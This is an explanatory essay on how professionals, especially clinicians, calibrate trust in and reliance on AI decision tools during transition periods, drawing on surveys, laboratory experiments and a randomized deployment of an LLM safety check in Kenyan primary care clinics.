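# Transition Periods and Trust Calibration When Professionals Start Using an AI Tool

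## Trust, reliance and what it means to calibrate them

When a hospital, court or firm introduces an AI tool, its staff have to decide in each case whether to act on the tool's output, such as a region marked on a radiologist's scan or a risk score next to a bail application. All such tools are sometimes wrong, and users both follow bad advice and ignore good advice. A common remedy is a *transition period*, a set time after introduction in which users get used to the tool, usually with training and support, before their employer expects full use. It is meant to help them learn when to follow the tool and when to overrule it. Employers and researchers often confuse this ability with liking the tool or using it every day.

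Surveys of clinicians show that trust in AI and use of it can differ. In *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026, 49% of clinicians said that they use AI for work. Only 37% called AI tools trustworthy, according to Rai's news report on the survey, *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. We can't tell from these two percentages how many people use a tool they distrust. Groups that trust AI more also do not always use it more. Elsevier's page for the series, *Clinician of the Future*, reports that 41% of nurses use AI, compared with 57% of doctors, yet 42% of nurses call the tools trustworthy, which is above the figure for all clinicians. Business Standard's *Indian clinicians trust AI more than global peers* reports the same pattern in India,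 where clinicians trust AI more than the world average but use it less.

American doctors may be the most surprising example of low trust alongside widespread use. Only 19% of Elsevier's respondents in the United States found AI tools trustworthy, while over 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI professionally. The two surveys sampled different people, and the AMA's respondents mostly use AI for documentation and summaries, tasks that doctors may feel require little trust.

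### The terms

*Trust* is an attitude, the degree to which users expect a tool to be right and are willing to act on its output. The standard source, a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See on trust in automation, describes it as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, whether the user follows the output in a given case. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, which is why *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) calls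 trust neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

*Appropriate reliance* means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, adopts a definition that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. *Over-reliance* is following a wrong output when the user could have done better. *Under-reliance* is overruling or ignoring the tool when it is right. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called these two failures misuse and disuse in a 1997 paper on automation.

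*Rejection* means persistently not using the tool, or routinely dismissing its output whatever it is. It goes further than under-reliance, because someone who under-relies still looks at the advice and can learn from it, while someone who never opens the tool cannot.

*Trust calibration* means adjusting a user's trust to match how reliable the tool is, overall and for each type of case. This can mean lowering trust. Browne, Bakker and colleagues argue in *Trust in Clinical AI* (2022) that designers of clinical tools should aim for trust that matches what the system can do, rather than simply promote trust.

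Over-reliance can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, or from *complacency*, which is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. The resulting mistakes are either *commission errors*, such as a doctor prescribing a drug because the tool wrongly recommended it, or *omission errors*, such as a doctor missing a tumour because the tool did not flag it.

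### Why trust scores and acceptance counts fall short

Most healthcare studies that explicitly measure trust in AI do so by asking people about it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Of the 57 that measured trust explicitly, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour, and 6 used a calibration measure that compared trust or reliance with some standard of correctness (some studies used more than one method). Strong and colleagues warn that a rise in reported trust, or in willingness to use a tool, is not evidence of calibrated reliance.

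Self-reports give some information about how much people rely on an AI system. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the system agreed with its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. A hospital would also need to know whether its staff agree with the advice when it is correct, because the agreement score would be the same if all the extra agreement were with wrong advice.

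The next easiest measure, counting how often users accept the tool's output, fails because of the same problem. Schoeffer and colleagues show why with ten yes-or-no decisions in which the tool is right seven times and the user accepts seven of its recommendations. The user could get four, six, eight or all ten decisions right, depending on which recommendations they accept, even though 70% acceptance of a 70% accurate tool looks like perfect calibration. If they accept the seven correct recommendations and override the three errors, all ten decisions are right. If they accept all three errors and only four of the correct recommendations, four decisions are right.

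Acceptance counts alone can show that a user overrides a tool too often. A user who overrides more than twice as many recommendations as the tool gets wrong will be less accurate than the tool, even after catching every error, because they reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones. In 100 cases, this happens beyond 30 overrides if the tool is 85% accurate, and beyond 10 if it is 95% accurate. A moderate override rate is very little evidence of whether the user relies on the tool appropriately.

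### Two rates

Schemmer and colleagues get round this by recording what the user thought first. The user decides alone, sees the tool's advice, and decides again. Cases in which user and tool agree from the start drop out, since nobody can tell whether the user relied on the tool or on their own judgement. Two rates remain:

- **Correct switching** (in their terms "relative AI reliance"): among cases where the user was first wrong and the tool right, the share in which the user switched to the tool's answer.
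- **Holding firm** ("relative self-reliance"): among cases where the user was first right and the tool wrong, the share in which the user kept their answer.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance requires both at once, although researchers have often examined the two rates separately. A user can maximize either rate without any skill, by always switching or never switching.

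Suppose a clinic has 100 cases, each a yes-or-no decision. The clinician's first answer and the tool's answer are both right in 65. Only the tool is right in 20, only the clinician in 10, and neither in 5. The clinician alone would score 75, and the tool alone 85. Clinician A switches to the tool's answer in 18 of the 20 cases where only the tool is right, but keeps the first answer in only 2 of the 10 where only the clinician is right. Clinician B switches in 10 of the 20 and keeps the first answer in all 10.

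| User | Correct switching (of 20) | Holding firm (of 10) | Final answers that match the tool's | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 0 | 10 | 70 | 75 |
| Always follows it | 20 | 0 | 100 | 85 |
| Clinician A | 18 | 2 | 96 | 85 |
| Clinician B | 10 | 10 | 80 | 85 |
| Clinician C (see below) | 18 | 8 | 90 | 91 |
| Perfect reliance | 20 | 10 | 90 | 95 |

A and B both finish at 85, the same as the tool would have alone. Schemmer and colleagues set a strict standard for appropriate reliance, which requires the human and tool together to outperform both the human alone and the tool alone. Neither clinician meets it, because A over-relies on the tool and B under-relies on it.

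They also differ in how well they tell good advice from bad. A switches in 90% of the cases where the tool is right and 80% of the cases where it is wrong, so A barely distinguishes the two. B switches in 50% and 0% of those cases, respectively, so B already has the harder skill and only needs to switch more often. Advice to "trust the tool more" could raise B's score to 95 but would do nothing for A, who would at most end up always following the tool and scoring 85.

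Perfect reliance gives 95 because the clinician and the tool are both wrong in the other five cases. No real user should expect to reach that. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a fairer benchmark, the best result obtainable by combining the information in the person's own prediction with the information in the tool's recommendation. If a clinician in the example knows only the tool's overall record, the best policy is to follow the tool in every disagreement, since it is right in 20 of the 30. That yields 85. Scoring higher requires knowing something about which cases the tool gets wrong.

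Calibrating trust by type of case helps here. Suppose that 10 of the 30 disagreements concern young children, and that the tool is wrong in 8 of those 10 but in only 2 of the other 20. Clinician C has learned this and follows the crude rule of trusting the tool except with young children. C reaches 91. C's final answers also match the tool's exactly as often as a perfect user's would, so a manager who looked only at acceptance could not tell the two apart.

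### What the rates show in practice

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged 16 more without feedback. The tool was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that its advice was right for half of them. One group saw only the tool's advice, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced it.

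These explanations raised correct switching from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while holding firm stayed about the same (72% and 69%). Trust was also nearly unchanged, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale without explanations and 4.40 with them, so anyone who had measured only trust would have reported that the explanations had no effect.

Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's advice in 30% of cases where it was right and 28% of cases where it was wrong. The two rates come from different cases, so the comparison is rough, but these participants seem to have seldom changed their minds, whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues read the 72% of cases in which participants resisted wrong advice as a sign that they could recognize it, but the numbers support a weaker conclusion. With explanations, the rates were 39% for right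 advice and 31% for wrong advice, a wider gap in the right direction. Neither group did significantly better with the tool than without it.

A single appropriate-reliance score that pools all cases can mislead. When most of the advice is right, the score can go up just because people follow more of it. In a later experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect.

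The two rates are hard to measure in practice because they require the user's first answer, which most workplaces never collect. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions, people make no independent judgement before they see the tool's output, and that asking for one may anchor them to their initial guess. A hospital that wants these figures has to change how its staff work, at least for a sample of cases.

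### The argument for a transition period

Employers have several reasons to give staff time with a new tool, and some of them have nothing to do with calibration. Technicians fix faults, managers adjust the workflow, and people feel less ambushed. As a way to calibrate trust, however, a transition period depends on five premises:

1. Users start with wrong expectations of the tool.
2. Use exposes the tool's errors to them.
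3. Users notice the errors and learn where they occur.
4. What they learn changes their decisions case by case.
5. The gain lasts.

If users' expectations are right from the start, a transition period has nothing to correct. Testing premise 1 requires measuring how often users expect the tool to be right before they first use it, and how often it is right on their own cases. Elsevier's 37% doesn't measure the first, because its respondents judged AI tools in general. Nobody knows what share of those tools deserves trust, so 37% could be too low, too high or about right. Browne and colleagues separate the trust people bring to their first encounter from the trust that develops in use. The first kind already reflects past experience, news and gossip, so it may well be wrong, and it may be wrong in different directions for people in the same ward.

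Checking Premise 2 is mostly a matter of counting errors. An employer can log the tool's outputs, have independent reviewers judge them, and count how many errors each user met during the period. If the tool is accurate, that number may be very small. A clinician who consults a tool ten times a week will meet one error every five weeks on average if the tool errs in 2% of cases. Users may also miss some of the errors they meet. In the 100-case example, the tool is wrong 15 times, but in 5 of those cases the clinician doesn't notice because they have made the same mistake.

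Omissions are even harder to notice. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) gives the example of a tool that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it returns "no findings" for a patient whose nodule is among the other 5%, the radiologist has no recommendation to question and may look less carefully. If the nodule is found later, the incident record shows a clinician's oversight and doesn't mention the tool. Karraz and Shahin offer this as a theory, without data of their own. They also predict that the more people trust a tool because of its correct alerts, the more reassured they will be when it flags nothing. If they are right, experience with a tool could make omission errors worse.

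Premise 3 requires that there be something to learn. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can identify, from random errors, which do not. If the errors are purely random, a user does best by always following the tool if it is better than they are on average and never following it if it is worse, and experience cannot improve on that rule. If the errors follow a pattern, the direct test of learning is to show users new cases and ask them to predict where the tool will fail. People who have been through the transition period should predict better than those who have not.

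Users who know where a tool fails may still not act on that knowledge, especially under time pressure. Evidence for premise 4 would come from measuring both reliance rates before and after the period and comparing them with those of a similar group that had no such period. A change in one rate is ambiguous on its own, because a user who has seen the tool make a bad mistake may simply follow it less, so that holding firm rises and correct switching falls. Strong and colleagues found studies in which trust dropped sharply after users saw errors, even though the tool was performing within its expected bounds. Those users had learned something, but relying on the tool less in all cases, which the research literature calls algorithm aversion, is not calibration.

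To test premise 5, researchers would have to repeat the same measurements months later, and again after any update to the tool. Such evidence is scarce. Strong and colleagues report that researchers in healthcare usually judged effectiveness by short-term performance on a task.

### Time, practice and information

A "transition period" can include time spent simply using the tool, hands-on practice on cases chosen for that purpose, and information about how the tool works and where it fails. *Onboarding*, meaning instruction or practice with a particular tool before or at first use, covers the last two.

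The components address different premises. With time alone, users see errors only as fast as the tool makes them, and only when somebody discovers that they were errors. A trainer who runs practice sessions can pick cases with known answers, include far more failures than a normal week would bring, and tell users at once when the tool was wrong. With information, users can learn where the tool fails without encountering the errors themselves. A sentence such as "unreliable in children under five" would give everyone clinician C's rule on the first morning, if they read it, believed it and remembered it when seeing a patient.

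To find out which component of a transition period improves reliance, researchers would have to vary the components separately, for instance by giving two groups the same weeks of use but only one of them practice with feedback. Real introductions rarely allow this. Browne and colleagues report that during the pilot of Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, the project team trained nurses in the first two weeks, held monthly meetings with emergency department leaders and changed the workflow after a month of feedback. The introduction of an AI safety check in Kenyan clinics also involved more than waiting. If reliance improves over such a rollout, researchers cannot tell from a before-and-after comparison whether the training, the meetings, the changed workflow or time itself caused the improvement.

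Demand for training is clear, though its size depends on how answers are counted. Rai reports that 32% of Elsevier's respondents said their institutions provide good AI training. In its press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), Elsevier says 68% reported insufficient training. The two figures add up to 100%, so Elsevier probably counted neutral answers as reports of insufficient training. Elsevier also sells decision tools to clinicians, so it has an interest in how hospitals respond.

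Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, 35 of which identified training and onboarding as a condition for using AI tools well. Studies that offered targeted training reported better diagnostic performance and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices. Only 11 of the 140 had designs focused on implementation, so the reviewers give the organisational findings less weight. These results concern instruction and practice, and do not show how much users learn from time with a tool alone.

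## How experience with a tool changes trust

In the simplest transition period, staff use the tool for a few weeks and draw their own conclusions. This can calibrate their trust only if the tool makes errors on the cases they see and somebody discovers those errors. The users must then remember the errors and connect them with a kind of case that they will recognize next time, such as X-rays of young children.

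### How many cases it takes to see an error

If a tool errs at random in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing at least one error in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 5% error rate, a clinician has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors in the first 20 cases, and needs 59 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These figures assume the clinician finds out about every error. If the clinician finds out about only a quarter of them, a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 239 cases.

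Errors that cluster in one kind of patient can take far longer to show up. Suppose a tool fails only in patients who make up 2% of cases, and fails for 5% of them. Those patients face the same 5% risk as before, but a clinician now needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the tool fail at least once.

| Where the tool errs | Errors discovered | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at ten cases a week |
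|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all cases | All | 59 | 6 weeks |
| 5% of all cases | A quarter | 239 | 24 weeks |
| 5% of a group that makes up 2% of cases | All | 2,995 | Nearly 6 years |
| 5% of a group that makes up 2% of cases | A quarter | 11,982 | 23 years |

A clinician also can't identify a pattern from one error. If the tool fails on an elderly patient with a pacemaker who was scanned on an old machine, the clinician can't tell whether the patient's age, the pacemaker or the machine was the problem. At a 5% error rate, the clinician needs 124 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even three errors.

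Over a short period, luck strongly affects how many errors a user sees. If 100 clinicians each use a tool with a 5% error rate on 20 cases and discover every error, about 36 will see none, 38 will see one, and 26 will see two or more. A clinician who saw no errors may think the tool is close to infallible, while a colleague who saw two may put its error rate at 10%, twice the true figure. Both estimates are reasonable given what each clinician saw, but 20 cases are too few to justify much confidence in either. Even 20 correct outputs in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 14%.

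A department can speed this up by pooling its cases. Twenty clinicians who each see ten cases a week will see 3,000 in 15 weeks. But somebody has to collect the errors and tell everyone about them, so the staff are then learning from information as well as from their own experience.

### Why clinicians may never find out

Researchers running an experiment know the right answer and can tell participants immediately, but clinicians often learn it late. If an emergency doctor sends a patient home and the symptoms return, the patient may go to a different hospital, and the doctor may not find out. A tumour that a radiologist and a tool both missed may turn up at the next screening, a year or more later, when the radiologist may not remember what the tool showed.

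Professionals sometimes never find out whether the tool was right. Doctors don't biopsy patients whom they and the tool both consider healthy. Treatment can also make it unclear whether an alarm was correct. If a nurse starts antibiotics after a sepsis alarm and the patient stays well, either the treatment worked or the patient never had sepsis. Similarly, a judge who detains a defendant because of a high risk score never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court.

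When clinicians have no independent answer to check against, they rely on their own judgement. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about a tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Thirty-three trusted the tool when it agreed with their own interpretation, and only 2 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The survey can't show who was right in those conflicts, so the scepticism may be justified. But a radiologist who judges the tool only by whether it agrees with them will learn nothing from the disagreements in which it was right, and will count shared mistakes as successes.

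The same radiologists had a worse opinion of the tool's false alarms than of its misses. Only 12 of the 65 agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, while 28 agreed that the tool rarely missed important haemorrhages. The tool may raise too many false alarms. But radiologists can dismiss a false alarm immediately, whereas they learn of a miss only if they find the bleed some other way, so their opinions could differ like this even if the tool made both kinds of error equally often.

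Hidden errors also distort what users learn. If a tool is 95% accurate and a clinician discovers only a quarter of its errors, the clinician will conclude that it is right almost 99% of the time, even after counting those errors perfectly. More experience will only make the clinician more confident in that estimate.

Some failures are easier to notice than others. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control task with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Participants whose aid disappeared took longer and lost some accuracy, but they knew they had to diagnose the faults without help, whereas wrong advice looks just like the earlier correct advice. A false "no findings" on a chest X-ray is probably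 closer to wrong advice than to a missing aid, because the radiologist still sees a normal-looking result.

### One failure against twenty successes

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested what happens when users discover an error. They expected two feedback loops. In the first, each correct output raises trust and makes users check less, and if nothing goes wrong, they check even less. In the second, a failure lowers trust and makes users check more, and this effect is stronger. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported the experiment. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gave a longer account of the same 88 engineering students, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

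The students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis and, if the student confirmed it, carried out the repair. Students could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. They had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had passed a test. The researchers had told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check it. After a wrong repair the alarm stayed red, so students found out about errors much sooner than most clinicians would.

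For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by another wrong one. The other half had the same sequences without the initial error.

The researchers tracked trust in the students who had the longer session. Among those without an early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell slightly below its starting level after the single wrong diagnosis at the end. Among those with an early failure, trust fell sharply at once and recovered slowly. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure. If this ratio always held, trust would hardly grow with a 95% accurate tool, which gives 19 correct outputs for each wrong one. But the ratio probably doesn't hold for long, since the second failure lowered trust less than the first.

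Students who had seen the early failure also checked the aid more thoroughly. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among the others, and did not take significantly longer. This difference in checking lasted for the whole session, even as trust recovered. When the aid gave its final wrong diagnosis, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 without one.

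The number of earlier correct diagnoses made no clear difference to how many students followed the wrong one. Of 44 students, 6 followed it after 5 correct diagnoses, and 5 of 44 did after 20. The theory of two loops predicts more such errors after a longer run of successes. In this experiment, a single failure had a larger effect than an extra hour and a half with a working aid.

Students sometimes followed a wrong diagnosis even after checking it. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading that contradicted it, and 4 of those 5 could not correctly recall what they had seen. In an earlier experiment in the 2012 paper, 11 of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had also opened all the necessary readings. A hospital that logs whether its doctors open the original scan may therefore overestimate how carefully they check the tool.

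Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a few hours in a laboratory can't reproduce effects that develop over months or years at work. The students also checked every diagnosis more carefully, which is not calibration. The extra checking took them a few clicks, but a doctor who reacted to one error by redoing the tool's work on every patient would lose most of the time the tool was supposed to save. The finding is still a reason to consider deliberately showing users failures during training.

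### Early errors and recent errors

People can notice large differences in a tool's accuracy by using it. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023), participants estimated jail time in 20 criminal cases with AI advice, and those who worked with a more accurate model trusted it more. But the order in which users encounter errors also affects trust, even when the total number of errors is the same.

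Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed this with pictures of insects and spiders. They analysed data from 111 people, some with training in entomology and some with little or no knowledge of it. Everyone saw the same 40 pictures with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right on 19 and wrong on 21. Some saw all the correct labels first, and others all the wrong ones. Participants judged for themselves whether each label was right, and they rated their trust after every five pictures.

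The order in which experts saw correct and incorrect labels made a large difference to their trust. Those who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lowered it as the errors came in, and 21 of 28 described this change afterwards. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust, and it stayed low. Only 8 of these 27 experts said that their trust had risen, and 5 said that it had fallen, although the classifier had gone from always wrong to always right. One expert reported noticing the improvement but distrusting the system's outputs by then.

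It was reasonable to distrust a classifier that was wrong more than half the time, so the experts who saw errors first were not obviously worse calibrated. But experts who saw the same 40 outputs in different orders gave different estimates of its accuracy. A real tool would also almost never make 21 errors in a row. Novices trusted the classifier in either order and overestimated its accuracy, most likely because they couldn't recognize the errors. Experience with a tool is of little use to people who can't tell when it is wrong and have nobody to tell them.

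Feedback did not fix this in one recent experiment. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people recruited online to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue, with advice from an automated assistant. Participants saw the right answer after each of 300 trials. For one group the assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants who started with the accurate assistant trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust changed significantly as the accuracy changed. By the end, people whose assistant had become perfect still tended to trust it less than people whose assistant had fallen to 50%.

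Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, found much more change. They reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with automated advice, saw the correct answer each time, and then estimated the probability that the next piece of advice would be right. On average the estimates moved towards the true accuracy but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. The most recent outcome had a large effect on the estimates.

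Strickland and colleagues compared several mathematical models of this learning. The simplest one that did well is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one case moves the estimate. The model that did best overall uses two such estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. In this model, people report the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, when they report the fast one.

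For students who began with 90% accurate advice, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was 0.31. With these values, if a user starts out correctly believing that the tool is right 90% of the time, the model predicts that their estimate will fall to 87% after one error. After a second error in a row, the model's two estimates differ by more than the threshold, and the prediction drops to 38%. One correct output then brings it back to 85%. The tool's accuracy has not changed, and a tool with a 10% error rate takes about 110 cases on average to make two errors in a row. These numbers are only an illustration, because people vary and other models fitted many of the students better.

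Giving extra weight to recent cases makes sense if the tool might have changed, but if its error rate is fixed, every past case should count equally. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one model, a model that counts cases equally best described at most 9% in any condition.

These results are hard to reconcile with Holland and Neyedli's, in which trust hardly changed. The studies asked different questions, which may explain part of the difference, since someone can expect the next output to be wrong and still agree with the statement "I can trust the automated system". The size of the changes in accuracy may also matter. In the condition where accuracy fell only from 90% to 70% for a while, a model with no learning best fit 47% of the students whose answers clearly favoured one model, though some of that 47% may not have been paying attention.

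In the ship experiments, errors were unrelated to the type of ship, so students could learn how often the advice was wrong but not where to expect errors. Strickland and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors did follow a pattern. There, how well people did with a tool depended on how simple the rule behind its errors was, and on whether the tool failed every time the rule applied or only sometimes. Strickland and colleagues also suggest that busy users may stop updating their estimates of how often a tool is wrong, which would be a problem in most hospitals.

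### Professionals over months and years

The best evidence that professionals learn where a tool fails comes from their own accounts. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists described learning an AI tool's typical errors and rechecking findings of that kind more carefully. "As we use it more, we learn where it often gets things wrong", one said. Radiologists are well placed to notice these errors because they can examine the same image as the tool. But interviews can't establish whether radiologists remember the tool's weak spots correctly, or whether they catch more errors as a result. *Is a score enough?*, a paper on AI severity scores in radiology, leaves open whether experience increases or reduces automation bias.

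Trust can grow even when people know about a tool's flaws. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. They readily pointed out its imperfections but still came to trust it over time. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust. The experts' trust may be well calibrated, if they know the flaws and work around them, or it may be habit. It is not possible to tell which from their trust alone.

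There is more data on programmers, though it still mostly measures attitudes. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used an AI coding assistant. After first using it in a lecture, 49.3% trusted it more and 16.9% trusted it less. After extended use, 39.4% reported more trust and 36.6% reported less. The students may have diverged because they met different errors, as the arithmetic above would predict, or because they reacted differently to the same ones.

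*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey of working developers, found that heavier users trust AI more on average, but how much a person uses AI only weakly predicts their trust. Concern about becoming too reliant on AI, which 58% of respondents shared, did not vary with use. The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show whether using the tools built trust or people who already trusted them used them more. Answers to two of the four questions in its trust score also rise with use almost by definition.

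How people use a tool matters as well as how long they use it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study that tracked chess players' use of AI feedback. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with the feedback. Two doctors who have both used a tool for six months could differ just as much if only one of them, after disagreeing with the tool, looks up what happened to the patient.

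Researchers have begun to measure clinicians' trust and reliance together over a series of cases. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, presented 21 fictional patients in a row, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a large language model. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it. The researchers had set in advance which recommendations were correct, so they could compare acceptance with correctness case by case. A study with fictional patients cannot test whether clinicians would discover such errors at work.

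Premise 2, that use exposes the tool's errors, is therefore the weakest part of the argument for time alone. It is often false for an accurate tool over a few weeks, and for any tool whose errors nobody follows up. Premise 3, that users notice errors and learn where they occur, is partly true. Experts notice errors they can recognize, but the evidence that they learn the pattern is mostly self-reported. Premise 4, that learning changes decisions, has some support, although the Berlin students became warier in general, not only where the aid was weak. Experience does change trust, but often in response to the tool's first or most recent outputs rather than its true error rate.

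## One deployment followed closely: an AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its staff a declared transition period when it introduced an AI tool in January 2025. After initial training, clinicians had a month to get used to the tool before Penda began coaching them. Half of the clinicians had no access to the tool, so Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues could compare the two groups throughout (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025).

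Patients at Penda usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship but is not a doctor. Clinical officers treat patients of every age for almost any complaint. The tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to a large language model and shows the officer the model's comments on possible mistakes.

### The 2024 version, used on request

Penda had tried an earlier version in February 2024, in which clinicians had to press a button in the patient's electronic record to get comments from OpenAI's GPT-4. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. They also held interviews and group discussions with 42 staff, seven of whom said they had at first feared that the tool would replace them or doubted that it would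 add anything to their own judgement.

Clinicians' confidence grew later, which Obong'o and colleagues attribute to continuing training, peer support and improved usability. One clinician recalled more than three training sessions before the tool arrived. These accounts fit the idea that people grow more comfortable with a tool over time, but the clinicians also had a lot of help, and the researchers did not study over-reliance.

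Some evidence suggests that the clinicians trusted the tool too much. They rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians who reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). The clinicians used the tool's advice selectively, leaving their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, but 67 of the harmful recommendations, more than half, still appeared in their final notes.

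Penda's quality team had checked 100 of the tool's responses early in 2024. It could assess 99 of them and rated none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. Either way, a hospital could give its staff a badly wrong error rate for a tool if it relies on an internal audit.

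Clinicians also tended not to press the button when they felt sure of a case, so the tool could not catch their mistakes in those cases. Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically.

### The 2025 version and its control group

In the 2025 version, the software sends the record to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. The model returns one of three colours:

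- **Green:** no concerns. The clinician sees a tick.
- **Yellow:** moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the comment.
- **Red:** a possible danger to the patient. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before going on.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the decision or keep it. In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The model returned a red alert because tests had found no parasites, and the clinician removed the drug.

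Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool. The final groups were 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. For the clinicians without access, the software ran in shadow mode, generating and recording alerts that nobody saw. Korom and colleagues could therefore count how many red alerts these clinicians would have received, and how many of the underlying problems remained at the end of the visit.

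The induction period ran from 30 January to 28 February 2025. Clinicians received training at the start, but Penda made no organized effort to get them to act on the alerts until the main period, from 1 March to 18 April. Respected colleagues at each clinic ("peer champions") then shared how they used the tool and gave weekly coaching. Managers contacted clinicians who seldom acted on alerts. Penda also told each clinician what share of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert and which decile they fell in among their peers.

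### Errors before and after the coaching began

To measure errors, 108 physicians read the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rates were for clinicians with the tool than for those without it in the same period, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Reduction in the induction period | Reduction in the main period |
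|---|---|---|
| History-taking and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations (tests) | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that treatment errors in the main period dropped from about 57% of visits to about 49%. In the induction period, the intervals for diagnosis and treatment include zero, so the tool may have made no difference to either.

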